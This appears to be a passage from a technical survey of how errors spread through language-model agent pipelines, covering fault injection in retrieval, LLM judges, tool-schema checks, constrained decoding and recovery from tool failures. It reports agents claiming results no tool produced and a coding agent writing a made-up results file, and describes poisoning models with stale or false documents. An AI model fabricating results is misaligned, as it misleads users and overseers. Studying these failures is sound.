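The selection favoured runs with confirmed faults. Judges had confirmed faults in only 23 of the 154 runs left out, so the table overstates how often injections at the later stages produced a fault.

The confirmation rates also measure different things. The injector overwrote the rewriter's output, for example by adding a wrong year, and it cut the embedder's query in half or misspelled a name. The judges' rules counted such changes as faults, so these injections were almost certain to be confirmed. For the generator, the injector only made the input harder, by placing the needed passage among passages about similar subjects. A fault then occurred only if the model made a mistake, which happened in 22% of runs. The generators were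 GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4o, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Llama 3.

The wrong answers are more informative about absorption. Of the 150 damaged queries, 131 still led to a correct answer. In 129 of the 150, the judges found no fault at any later stage, so the search had usually found what it needed despite the damage. But when the retriever lost the needed passages, 49 of 50 answers were wrong, as expected from the data-processing inequality.

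Naveed and colleagues did not repeat the clean runs, so ordinary variation between runs may account for some of the wrong answers. It probably accounts for only a few, since just 5 of the 158 runs without a confirmed fault at the targeted stage ended in a wrong answer.

Their tool, RAGLog, locates a fault from the record of calls, without knowing the correct answer. One of its checks lists the pieces of information that the question requires and follows each through the pipeline. If no retrieved passage contains a piece, the check points to the retriever. If the piece appears only in passages that the reranker excluded, the check points to the reranker. If the generator received the piece but left it out, the check points to the generator. Trained classifiers combine this result with other checks on wording and similarity. Using Claude Haiku 5.5, RAGLog flagged the right stage in 90% of the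 322 confirmed cases. The coding agent Claude Code reached 80% with the same model, and Codex reached 87% with GPT-5.5. But RAGLog raised more false alarms, flagging 14% of the injected runs in which the judges had found no fault.

### Language models as judges

The choice of judge can change the result more than the fault does. Gurram's main figures come from a program that worked out the correct result of each task and checked the agent's tool calls and answer against it. Gurram also gave the same 1,085 pairs to a panel of GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash. By the panel's judgments, errors rose by 2.5 points instead of 22.0, which would lower q from 46% to 8%. The panel could compare each answer only with a description of the task, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", and it marked about two thirds of the answers wrong with or without the fault.

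People given the same descriptions also made mistakes. All three annotators agreed on 91 of 100 runs, but their majority verdict conflicted with the program's in 18 cases. The recalculated results supported the program in 16 of these and the annotators in none. Because the annotators all lacked the same information, their agreement was weak evidence of accuracy.

The judge in *SSCBench*, a language model given the record of each run and a description of the fault, made the opposite error. It found 83% of the runs in which the agent had relied on the fault, but it also reported reliance in 16 of 20 runs where the agent had received the fault and not relied on it, compared with 5 of 32 clean runs. A judge that reacts to the presence of a fault makes absorption look rarer than it is. The *SSCBench* judge also identified the exact step of first reliance in only 49% of cases, so it is too unreliable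 for deciding which stage let the error through.

A judge's answers match a human's more often when the question is simpler. Kraishan first asked a judge whether an agent had ignored a problem, acknowledged it or explained it away, and its answers matched a human's poorly. When the question was only whether the agent had treated the result as a problem, the judge and the human agreed in 85.9% of cases. Reference answers also help, but judges who have them can still disagree. Naveed and colleagues gave reference answers to two judges, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and needed a third model to settle disagreements in 181 of the 480 injected runs.

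### How injected faults differ from natural ones

Most experiments corrupt what a tool receives or returns, but natural errors often start inside the agent. Wang and colleagues traced the error in each of their 95 failed runs to its source. The error started in the agent's own plans, notes or beliefs in 71 runs, at the interface with a tool in 10, and in the outside environment in only 2. An agent that handles corrupted tool replies well may therefore still be poor at correcting its own bad decisions.

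The measured absorption rate also depends on the mix of faults. In the retrieval study, 60% of the runs with a confirmed injected fault still gave a correct answer, compared with 37% of the runs with natural faults. Almost half of the confirmed injected faults were damaged queries at the embedder, which did little harm. The 1,500 natural runs contained only 10 embedder faults, but 227 at the retriever and 329 at the generator.

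Natural faults were also harder to find. Claude Code detected 69% of the faulty stages in injected runs and 46% in natural ones, while Codex detected 74% and 40%. A wrong year or half a query may be easier to spot than an answer that leaves out one requested fact.

An injected fault may not have the same effect as a natural one, even if the two look identical. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, trained small models to recognise injected mistakes in written calculations. On multiplication, a one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model recognised 83% of injected mistakes but only 20% of the natural mistakes made by a version trained without injected ones, although the injector could exactly reproduce 99% of a sample of those natural mistakes. Wu and colleagues conclude that natural mistakes depend on their context, so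 copying the wrong number is not enough to reproduce them. A model may be least able to recognise mistakes in the places where it is most likely to make them.

This problem is smaller for a wrong database figure, which comes from outside the model. A more realistic test of the model's own errors would save the state of real runs just after a mistake and let the later stages continue from there. Each kind of mistake would appear as often as it does in normal use.

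## Query writing, retrieval and answer writing

When an agent looks something up, a query writer turns the question into a search query, a retriever returns matching documents, and an answer writer uses them to write a reply. Changing one word in the query can change which documents the retriever returns, but the answer writer often gives the same answer from either set.

### Why one word can change the documents

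A typical retriever scores every document for its similarity to the query and returns the k documents with the highest scores. Suppose the warehouse agent searches the company's files for "storage costs" with k = 5, and the fifth and sixth documents score 0.71 and 0.70. If changing the query to "warehouse costs" lowers the fifth document's score by just 0.01 and raises the sixth's by the same amount, the answer writer receives the sixth document instead of the fifth.

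*PAGR* (2026), a paper on the theory of retrieval, proves that a new query returns the same top k documents if it shifts no document's score by more than ε and the score gap between the last document included and the first one excluded is larger than 2ε. With a gap of 0.01, only shifts below 0.005 are guaranteed to leave the top k unchanged. Retrieval can therefore absorb small changes completely, then abruptly return different documents when the changes get larger. The guarantee covers only stability, since a biased retriever can return the same wrong documents every time.

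Including near-ties makes a ranking cutoff less abrupt. *Assumption-free stability for ranking problems* (2025) did this for lists of top films from the Netflix Prize ratings, which made them far more stable and lengthened the top-20 lists to only 21.2 films on average. Longer lists help retrieval for a similar reason. *Out of Style* (2025) found that rewording a query mostly pushes the right documents down the ranking instead of losing them, so retrieving more documents reduced the harm but didn't eliminate it.

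Reranking also helped in those tests, but rerankers can be more sensitive to how a query is phrased than retrievers that compare embeddings. In *MultiConIR* (2025), changing a query from an instruction to a description reversed rerankers' preferences in more than 20% of cases, and in 33.8% for the worst reranker. The rate for embedding retrievers was 8% to 16%.

### Why the answer often stays the same

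An answer can stay the same when the retrieved documents change because the new ones contain the same fact, or because they help the model recall it from training, as *IRB* (2026) suggests. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) measured the effect of changing documents by rewording questions without changing their meaning. Llama-3.1-8B answered each version from five retrieved documents, and a language-model judge compared the answers. The researchers then repeated the test with the same documents for every version.

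| Question set | Overlap between documents | Agreement between answers | Agreement with the same documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 32.5% | 77.8% | 88.5% |
| HotpotQA | 46.0% | 62.5% | 71.9% |
| MuSiQue | 36.6% | 48.2% | 69.7% |

Overlap is the number of documents in both lists divided by the number in either. For lists of five, 32.5% means two or three documents were the same. On TriviaQA, which asks for single facts, answers mostly agreed even though about half the documents had changed. Keeping the documents fixed removed about half the remaining disagreement, so the rest came from the new wording's effect on the answer writer. Fixing the documents helped twice as much on MuSiQue, probably because its questions combine several facts and a changed list can omit any of them.

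Whether a model answers from its training when retrieval fails depends on its instructions. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested a model that was instructed to answer only from the documents. Given three true but irrelevant passages, the model declined to answer in all 147 runs. It could name Colin Kaepernick's football team without any documents, but replied "Not enough information" when its search failed to find the answer. The instruction guards against invented answers, but it also removes one way to absorb a retrieval error.

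### Measuring the gain between stages

*QUIVER* (Nilayam and Nayak, 2026) measures how changes move through three pipelines, using more than 8,200 recorded runs. Two are commercial products. In System P, a rewriter turns the user's message into search queries, a stage called discovery retrieves documents, a planner chooses what to do next and a composer writes the reply. In System Q, a fast and a slow planner work in parallel, followed by a search, a reranker and a generator. The third pipeline answers HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two articles. It writes a query, retrieves documents, writes a second query, retrieves again and answers. The paper doesn't name the language models, which ran at temperature 0 to make outputs more repeatable.

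Most of the data come from running the same question several times and comparing the runs in pairs. The changes are therefore mainly ordinary run-to-run variation, with no injected fault. Nilayam and Nayak calculate the distance between two outputs in a way that suits the type of data:

- Two categories have a distance of 0 if they match and 1 if they don't.
- Two sets of documents have a distance of 1 minus their overlap, so two sets of 20 that share 15 have a distance of 1 − 15/25 = 0.4.
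- Two texts have a distance of 1 minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is 0 if the embeddings point in the same direction.

For an output with several fields, the distance is the average over the fields. The edge sensitivity of a connection between two stages is its mean gain over all pairs of runs in which the earlier stage's outputs differ by more than 0.01.

A second measure, occurrence-lift, is the chance that a later stage's output changes when the earlier stage's output has changed, minus the chance that it changes when the earlier output has not. It resembles the error permeability of a software module, with a correction for random variation. The lift from rewriter to discovery was 0.994, so the documents nearly always changed when the query did and almost never otherwise. From the stage that classifies the user's message to the planner, the mean gain was 0.86 but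 the lift was only 0.04, because the planner's output changed almost as often when the classification stayed the same.

| Pipeline | Connection | Mean gain | Median gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | First query to first documents | 1.37 | 0.86 |
| HotpotQA | First query to second query | 3.23 | 1.18 |
| HotpotQA | Second documents to answer | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| System P | Rewriter to discovery | 1.13 | 0.65 |
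| System P | Planner to composer | 1.07 | 0.54 |
| System P | Discovery to composer | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| System Q | Reranker to generator | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The answer-writing stage absorbed changes in the documents in all three pipelines. When Nilayam and Nayak replaced the HotpotQA pipeline's retriever with BM25, an older keyword-based method, the gain from documents to answer was 0.40, still far below 1. Gains close to 1 were less stable. The gain from the first documents to the second query was 0.82 with the original retriever and 1.18 with BM25.

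The medians show that a connection can have a mean gain above 1 even when it shrinks most changes. On the two System P connections that the paper classes as amplifiers, 52% to 65% of changes shrank, while 12% to 23% grew by more than half, a few of them about sevenfold. For example, if eight out of ten changes halve and two quadruple, the mean gain is 1.2. Nilayam and Nayak trace the large gains to single-word changes that pushed documents across the retrieval cutoff, and to categories that flipped at the composer. An engineer who wants to prevent the rare large changes has to look for those boundaries, because reducing the average change may leave them in place.

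### When a small change alters the route

Some changes affect which stages run. System P's planner, for example, can choose to run a tool, search again or have the composer write the reply. Two runs of the same message followed different sequences of stages in 12.9% of pairs in System P and 25.1% in System Q. The HotpotQA pipeline's sequence is fixed, so it never varied.

Nilayam and Nayak describe one pattern as "amplify-then-flip". The rewriter's output changes by about 0.225, and the retrieved documents change by more, about 0.367. In the planner's output, the field that decides the next step then switches category, yet the measured change is only about 0.01, which looks like almost complete absorption. A distance averaged over all fields is poor at detecting such a switch, but 0.01 is still surprisingly low. With equal weights, one flipped category among the planner's five or six output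 fields should give at least 0.16, so the calculation apparently gave the decisive field almost no weight.

The researchers deliberately changed System P's stages to test cause and effect. Using a different prompt for the rewriter changed the route in 37.5% of 515 pairs. Forcing the classifier to request a web search did so in 75.9%, because it added a stage. The paper compares the 37.5% with the 12.9% for ordinary repeats and concludes that upstream changes cause route changes. They probably do, but the size of the increase is uncertain because the 115 messages tested were chosen for being close to a change of route.

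The bifurcation threshold is the smallest change in a stage's output that comes with a different route. For the rewriter it was about 0.25, which the paper calls an upper bound because few of the tested changes were smaller than 0.4. The amplify-then-flip example already lies slightly below it. Changes above the threshold usually left the route unchanged, as 62.5% of the prompt swaps did, so the threshold doesn't separate safe changes from dangerous ones.

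When an agent decides for itself whether to search, that decision is another point where its route can change. Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues (2026), in *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations*, had people reword questions without changing their meaning. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reversed its decision about whether to search on up to 55% of questions.

An agent's steps can also diverge gradually from those of the original run. In one of Jang and colleagues' examples, a question compares the directors of two films, and the reworded version contains a typing error. The first two search queries were almost identical to those for the original question. The third was slightly different and retrieved none of the needed documents. The fourth, which included the phrase "korean movie director" for *Harvest: 3,000 Years*, an Ethiopian film, also retrieved nothing useful.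 *AgentDiff* (2026) reports a similar delay with Qwen2.5-14B. When rewording affected a task's meaning, the agent's first action stayed the same, but its reasoning diverged from the original from the second step on. Comparing only the first actions of two runs would miss both cases.

### How much of the measured gain is real

The gain of 3.23 from the first query to the second comes mostly from the second query's own randomness. When the first query stayed the same, the second still differed by 0.280 on average. If the first query changes by 0.05 and the second by its usual 0.28, the gain is 5.6 even if the first change had no effect.

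The published averages allow a rough correction. In the 1,344 pairs where the first query changed, it changed by about 0.260 and the second query by about 0.316. Subtracting the 0.280 that occurs anyway gives

(0.316 − 0.280)/0.260 ≈ 0.14

The correction is rough because questions with a stable first query may differ from the others. It lowers the pipeline's largest reported gain between neighbouring query stages from above 1 to below 1, so that step now counts as absorbing errors rather than amplifying them. It also lowers the gain from documents to answer from 0.28 to about 0.10, so the answer writer absorbed more than the paper reports. The gain from the first query to the first documents stays above 1, at about 1.15, because this retriever always returned the same documents for the same query.

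Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't remove this randomness. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) found that coding agents' success rates varied between runs about as much at temperature 0 as at higher settings. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) stopped coding agents partway and let the same model continue from an exact copy of the situation. At temperature 0, the continuation differed from the original in 90% to 96% of cases for Qwen3-4B, and in about half for Qwen3-14B, which ran in a different compressed format. The baseline therefore has to come from the same model on the same serving system.

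Small denominators inflate the gains further. The highest gain in the paper is 9.0, from System Q's fast planner to its reranker. On average, the planner's output changed by 0.180 and the reranker's by 0.538, a ratio of 3.0. The mean of the individual ratios is three times higher because pairs in which the planner's output barely changed count heavily. The 24,693 pairs also come from only 1,497 runs of 209 messages, so the most frequent messages dominate the result.

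The gains are also hard to interpret because distances between document sets and distances between texts are on different scales. Replacing one of five documents gives a distance of 0.33, while replacing one word may move a query's embedding much less. This difference may explain a gain above 1 from query to documents, or below 1 from documents to answer. Comparing the first query with the final answer reduces the problem because both are text. In the HotpotQA pipeline, the mean gain between them was 1.19 and the median 0.27, and correcting for randomness lowers the mean to about 0.18. The conclusion that these later stages absorb most variation in the query therefore still holds, though the exact figure depends on how well embeddings capture differences in meaning.

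Nilayam and Nayak also tested whether multiplying the gains along a path predicts the effect at its end. For System P, the product was 0.356 from the rewriter to the composer, where the measured gain was 0.366, and 0.916 from the classifier to the composer, where the measured gain was 0.879. Both predictions were within about 4%, but these are only two cases, and the paper used the path with the largest product out of three from the rewriter to the composer. The same method fails on the HotpotQA pipeline, where the measured gain was 1.19. Multiplying the gains stage by stage gives 0.33, and the path with the largest product gives 2.25. A product of mean gains is affected by the random variation in each of them. REPA, the method in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, also combines local measurements, but it fits a model of each stage instead of multiplying single numbers.

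System Q's reranker varied more between identical runs than any other stage, but the generator absorbed most of that variation. When the team removed the reranker, answers improved and became more consistent, according to Nilayam and Nayak, who give no figures. This result doesn't depend on exact gains. The absorption had made it hard to notice that the reranker added variation without improving quality.

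### Stable answers from wrong documents

All these gains measure change, and a change is not always an error. Two runs that give the same wrong answer have a distance of 0, and an answer writer that ignores a newly retrieved document may be ignoring the only correct one. Testing whether the answer writer absorbs errors requires documents known to be wrong.

In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) gave models documents containing guidance that was once correct but no longer applied. They counted only questions that a model answered correctly without documents. One outdated document overturned 30% of a small Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a small Qwen model's. Telling the models to follow the document raised the rates to 66% and 75%. In a separate test, GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, gave up 74 of 83 correct medical answers.

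Retrieving correct documents alongside wrong ones can help a model keep a correct answer. In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026), GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 abandoned correct answers more often as the share of wrong documents rose, doing so 57% and 56% of the time when all were wrong. But an agent can still be misled when most sources are correct. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built an artificial web about invented people and events and placed one false article at the top of the first search results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, although several truthful articles contradicted the false one and the agent could search for up to 100 rounds.

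The answer writer thus absorbs the change when one document is replaced by another that supports the same answer, but it often repeats an error that a document states plainly. This fits Naveed and colleagues' fault-injection results, where most damaged queries did no harm but losing the needed passages almost always led to a wrong answer.

Labeling documents with expiry dates can make outdated ones less harmful. Ahmed and colleagues showed models the same old guidance with a current date either before or after the guidance had lapsed. Changing the current date alone had little effect on the answers. When the prompt also stated when the guidance stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the current answer in all 50 cases, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 47 or 50, depending on whether the statement was in prose or a table. A price list in the warehouse agent's files should therefore carry an expiry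 date as well as a publication date.

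## Tool schemas and the checking of tool calls

Before a tool call runs, a program can check it against the tool schema, the machine-readable description of the tool's name, its arguments and the values each argument may take. Like a compiler's type check, this check is deterministic and needs no language model. It stops every call that breaks the schema, but a call can satisfy the schema and still be wrong.

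### One tool and four wrong calls

Suppose a user asks for a flight from Madrid to London on 14 March 2027, and the agent has a tool called `book_flight`. The schema requires a date, plus an origin and a destination from the list of cities the airline serves. The agent writes its call in JSON, a text format for named values. After parsing the text, the program runs the checks in Iyer's *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026):

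1. Parse the text, and return an error if it isn't valid JSON.
2. Look up the tool's name, and return an error if no such tool exists.
3. Return an error if the call has an argument the schema doesn't list, or lacks a required one.
4. Return an error if a value has the wrong type or lies outside the allowed values.
5. Run the tool.

| Mistake in the call | Step that stops it | What the agent gets back |
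|---|---|---|
| Closing brace missing | 1 | "Invalid JSON" |
| No date | 3 | "Date missing" |
| Date is 30 February | 4 | "Not a valid date" |
| Destination is Lisbon | None | A confirmed booking to Lisbon |

The third result depends on how carefully someone wrote the schema. If it only requires text in the pattern YYYY-MM-DD, the impossible date 2027-02-30 passes, and many validators don't enforce the stricter date format unless a developer turns that check on. Step 2 is also easy to leave out. Iyer tested a validator that checked only arguments, and it accepted every call to an invented tool because such a tool has no schema to violate.

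A tool schema defines which calls are valid. The check rejects a call and reports a failure if an error makes the call invalid, but it always misses errors that leave the call valid. Rejection alone doesn't absorb an error, because the agent still has to write the correct call. However, the tool never ran, so retrying can't duplicate an action, such as by booking a second seat.

### Shrinking the set of valid calls

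The share of wrong calls that satisfy the schema depends on the tools. Iyer generated 400 calls that gave one tool the arguments of another, and 61 of them (15%) satisfied the schema, because tools for similar jobs share field names and types. With tools modelled on the API-Bank benchmark, only 1.5% of such calls satisfied it.

Designers can make a tool reject more wrong calls. If the destination field accepts free text, "Lodnon" passes. Restricting the field to a list of cities stops that typo, but still lets the agent enter Lisbon when it should have entered London. A rule that covers several fields can reject a return date before the departure date, or a route that the airline doesn't fly. The tool can also require a flight identifier from an earlier search instead of a city. If a search for Madrid to London returned eight flights, only those eight identifiers are valid, and all of them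 lead to London. The agent can still pick the wrong flight, and if it searched for Lisbon by mistake, all eight are wrong.

None of these rules checks the call against the user's request. *Gecko* (2026) adds a language model that checks whether the values make sense, for example whether an interest rate lies between 0 and 1, and accepts them in unclear cases. The model receives only the call and the schema, so it has no basis for rejecting "Lisbon" when the user asked for London.

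Stricter rules also reject calls that express the right action in the wrong form. When Iyer tested ten models, 21 of the 168 type errors were numbers written as text, such as "100" in quotation marks, which a lenient program could have converted. When two servers offered a tool with the same name, Iyer's strict rule also rejected every correct call that didn't specify the server. Letting the program choose between equally trusted servers prevented these rejections, but the two tools might behave differently.

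In *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) rewrote one set of tools in up to 32 equivalent ways and gave eleven models the same 2,748 tasks. Success ranged from zero to 97%. Merging all the tools of a domain into one lowered success by a median of 19 points, largely because some older Qwen models kept calling the tools by their original names. The check rejected these calls even when the intended action was right. Newer models made almost none of these errors, but GPT-6 Luna's success still varied by 32 points depending on the schema.

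Requiring the model to look up identifiers was one of the less harmful changes. Qwen3-4B completed 77% of tasks both with the original tools and when it had to look up an identifier first. It completed only 7% when it had to request the list of tools and argument names before calling anything.

### What happens after a valid wrong call

Gurram's fault-injection experiment shows what happens when a call like the booking to Lisbon goes through, because the altered argument always satisfied the schema. A structured validator scored the runs and also checked whether the agent had made the right changes to stored data.

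The table compares the validator with an older score that accepted an answer if it shared some wording with a stored reference. The columns for these two checks cover 306 runs without a fault per model, and the last two columns cover 175 pairs of runs (35 of each for o3-mini). The final column gives q, the share of faults that got through, calculated with the formula in the section on fault injection.

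| Model | Correct by validator | Correct by wording | Rise in errors with the fault | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 77.1% | 54.3% | 34.3 points | 44% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.3% | 71.2% | 32.6 points | 46% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 66.3% | 74.2% | 24.6 points | 37% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 56.5% | 60.8% | 33.1 points | 57% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 47.1% | 68.3% | 36.0 points | 77% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.7% | 52.6% | 2.9 points | 9% |
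| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 5.6% | 63.4% | 0.6 points | 11% |

For the 22-point rise over all models, the 95% confidence interval was 18.4 to 25.5 points.

In 79 of GPT-4o-mini's 175 runs with the fault, at least one call failed the schema check, and in 95 runs no call ran at all, so its low figure doesn't mean that it absorbed the fault. The prompt named the tools but not their arguments, so models had to guess and wrote, for instance, `duration` instead of `duration_minutes`. When Gurram showed GPT-4o-mini the schemas in a separate run without faults, its accuracy rose from 28.2% to 54.5%. Showing a model the schema can therefore prevent errors that a check could only reject.

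The fault turned a correct result into a wrong one in 286 cases. In 157 of these, the agent never repeated the call with the right argument, even though in 152 of the 157 it had originally written the right argument. It could have learned of the change only from the tool's reply. In another 48 runs the agent left the task unfinished, in 39 it ended by refusing, and in 27 it claimed results or actions that no tool had produced.

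Counting schema errors did not help detect wrong arguments either. Gurram tested a monitor that stops a run at the second rejected or failed call. It stopped 3.2% of 374 runs with a wrong but schema-valid argument, and 3.5% of runs of the same tasks without one. In *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, a small pilot with one local model, Sigdel and Baral (2026) similarly found that schemas reduced malformed calls but not badly chosen ones. The model completed no task with or without schemas.

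### How the error message reaches the model

After a rejection, the model has to correct the call. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) found in *Same Error, Different Recovery* that whether it does can depend on where the error message appears and what accompanies it. They tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. One kind of error resembled a schema rejection and came with a message that named the value to change.

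Such a message normally sits in the tool's reply. The researchers added a sentence telling the model to call again with the corrected value, deleted the failed call and described it in a note in the user's message, or did both. The table gives the share of 60 cases in which the model's next action was the corrected call.

| Model | Error in tool's reply | Reply plus sentence | Note | Note plus sentence |
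|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48% | 87% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2% | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 93% | 92% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 13% | 87% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 38% | 100% | 87% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 33% | 98% | 93% | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 23% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

The added sentence states the desired action, so the test measures whether models follow advice rather than whether they can diagnose the error. A schema checker can readily supply that advice because it has already identified what is wrong with the call.

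Deleting the failed call made Llama models less likely to stop and tell the user when an error could not be fixed, such as a denied permission. Llama-3.3-70B correctly did so in 95% of cases with the ordinary message, but in only 2% when the note replaced the failed call. When the researchers kept the failed call and put the same note in a new user message after it, the model stopped every time. Wording alone didn't help the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, which kept calling tools in all 60 cases even when told not to call any tool again.

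In these synthetic cases, keeping the failed call made almost no difference to the other models' average score. In 90 cases built from real coding sessions, Qwen3.6-27B acted correctly 58% of the time with the call kept and 46% with it deleted. With the ordinary message, it acted correctly about 24% of the time. These cases come from only six sessions, so the size of the effect elsewhere is uncertain.

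Woo and colleagues then built the better form into the software that runs the models. This software had to recognise and classify errors from their text. On explicit errors in ToolMaze, a benchmark of tool failures, success rose by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. Success did not measurably improve on Kraishan's tasks. The software gave the right advice for only 30% of ToolMaze's explicit errors and the wrong advice for 4%. A version given the type of every fault scored another 17 to 19 points higher, even though it put its advice in the tool's reply.

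When a data service refused access, a coding agent also reported the problem more often with the new form, in all 12 runs compared with 7 of 12 without it. In 5 of the 12 runs without the new form, the agent wrote a results file, which it must have made up.

### Forcing the model to write valid calls

Software can prevent a model from writing an invalid call instead of rejecting the call afterwards. In constrained decoding, the software blocks every token that would break the schema and redistributes the probability among the remaining tokens. Many tool-calling interfaces promise some enforcement of this kind. Iyer gave ten models prompts designed to provoke wrong calls. On average, 38% of the prompts succeeded in doing so when the models wrote plain JSON, compared with 16% when they used their provider's tool-calling interface. Calls to invented tools fell from 34 to 3. Part of the improvement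 came from refusals, since Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no call on at least 70% of the prompts through the interface. Llama-3.1-8B did slightly worse with the interface than without it.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that blocking invalid tokens can't lower accuracy if the prompt and the reasoning before the answer stay the same and the schema allows the right answer. If P is the probability of the right answer without the constraint, then

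accuracy with the constraint = P/Z

Z is the share of probability on allowed tokens, multiplied over every token of the right answer, so it is never above 1. Suppose a model answers correctly 60% of the time, gives a valid wrong answer 20% of the time, and starts with an invalid token the other 20%. Blocking that token raises accuracy to 0.60/0.80 = 75%, but it also raises the share of valid wrong answers from 20% to 25% and leaves no loud failures. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) gives a hypothetical example in which a model starts to write "89,000", the software blocks the comma, and the model produces 890000. A pipeline that handles loud failures well may be better off letting the model write "89,000" and rejecting it.

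Asking a model for a specific format can also make it reason less well. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested six open models on mathematics, science and logic questions. Average accuracy was 61.5% with free text, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format such as JSON, and 55.7% when the software also enforced it. Most of the loss came from the request. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast lost nothing on average. GPT-5.4 nano also coped when the prompt only asked for a format, but enforcing XML cut its mathematics score by 59 points because the model filled the answer field with placeholders.

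Nguyen and colleagues agree that the prompt causes most of the loss, but in their tests of open models enforcement raised accuracy. Scoring probably explains some of the difference, because Nguyen and colleagues counted an answer that broke the format as wrong, whereas Lee and colleagues tried to recover it. The stricter scoring is more realistic for a pipeline where the next stage can't read a malformed answer. Narrower types, such as exactly four letters for a puzzle whose answers all have four, helped most, with gains of up to 17.4%.

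Lee and colleagues warn against applying their results to tool calls, where a correct answer must also be in the correct format. *Natural Language Tools* (2025) tested tool calls directly. When models wrote YES or NO beside each tool's name instead of producing JSON, accuracy rose from 69.1% to 87.5%. *The Remarkable Effectiveness of Providing AI Agents with Natural Language Tools* (2026) reports a replication with 14 models. The YES/NO method also makes choosing a tool a separate step, so the change in format may not account for the whole gain.

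Letting the model reason in free text and constraining only the final output avoids much of the loss. In Lee and colleagues' tests, answering freely and reformatting in a second call significantly improved results in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and worsened them in two. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) reports that writing a free-text draft first raised a one-billion-parameter model's share of correct and valid answers on school mathematics from 15% to 39%. In *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026), switching to constrained output too early cut the reasoning short and lowered results on school mathematics by over 30%.

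## Retrying and re-planning after a tool fails

A call that satisfies the schema can still fail inside the tool. A database may time out, disappear or return a false figure. To recover, the agent has to notice the problem, choose a way around it and then finish the task. Suppose agents notice 60% of failures, choose a suitable action for 80% of those and then finish the task 80% of the time. They would recover from about 38% of failures. Better planning and execution could raise that to 60% at most, because an agent has no reason to change a plan that seems to be working.

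Re-planning can also amplify an error. Suppose the warehouse agent accepts the false $4.8 million figure, calculates that one extra warehouse can't hold that much stock, and changes its plan to rent two. The new plan is sensible given that figure, but it addresses a shortage of space that doesn't exist.

### Noticing loud and quiet failures

In October 2026, Kraishan compared loud tool failures, which come with an error message, with quiet ones, which return a well-formed but wrong value. Six models attempted each of 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel or trading shares, twice without a fault and twice with each of four faults. They were a standard model and a reasoning model from each of the Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3 families. A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it acts. The two Claude models repeated the whole set with an extra instruction, bringing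 the total to 1,920 trials. Kraishan left out those in which a planned fault never took effect and analysed the other 1,694.

| Fault | Agent treated the result as a problem | Same end state as a clean run | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% | 0.0 |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | 0.5 |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% | 1.5 |
| Renamed argument | 91.2% | 59.2% | 1.9 |
| Wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% | 0.6 |

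Agents reported a problem after 91.3% of loud failures and 58.8% of quiet ones. They also reported one in 26.8% of trials where the call had succeeded, so some of their reports after failures were probably false alarms too. If false alarms are independent of real noticing, the correction used earlier for q implies that agents noticed 88% of loud failures and 44% of quiet ones.

The three loud faults call for different responses, yet agents noticed them at almost the same rate. Agents seem to react to the error message more than to the content of the result. To notice a wrong value, an agent has to compare it with something else, such as by checking a fuel level against the size of the tank.

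Telling the two Claude models to check briefly after every call whether the result was as expected didn't help. They detected 60.6% of quiet failures without the extra instruction and 59.6% with it.

### What the end state leaves out

Clean runs of the same task often end in different states, so Kraishan judged recovery against the 63.3% baseline in the table. The baseline varied by model, from 84.4% for the standard Claude model to 41.7% for three of the other models. A timeout lowered recovery by about four points, which is within ordinary variation. Only a missing tool, which no retry can restore, clearly lowered recovery.

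Wrong values barely changed the end state, even though agents missed 41% of them, because this score ignores what an agent tells the user.

Scores for completed tasks can miss the same damage. In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) injected faults modelled on real incidents into tasks from the ToolMaze benchmark. The resulting wrong values spread to later steps in about a fifth of the runs where the researchers could trace them, and about two thirds of those runs still passed.

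### From noticing a problem to acting on it

The reasoning models in Kraishan's experiment noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than the standard models but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Their recovery rate was 2.4 points lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 9.3 points lower to 4.5 points higher. Kraishan counted only problems that an agent mentioned, so the reasoning models may have noticed some faults without reporting them. The gap in noticing ranged from 4 points for DeepSeek to 17 for Qwen, and three pairs of models are too few to establish how reasoning models behave in general.

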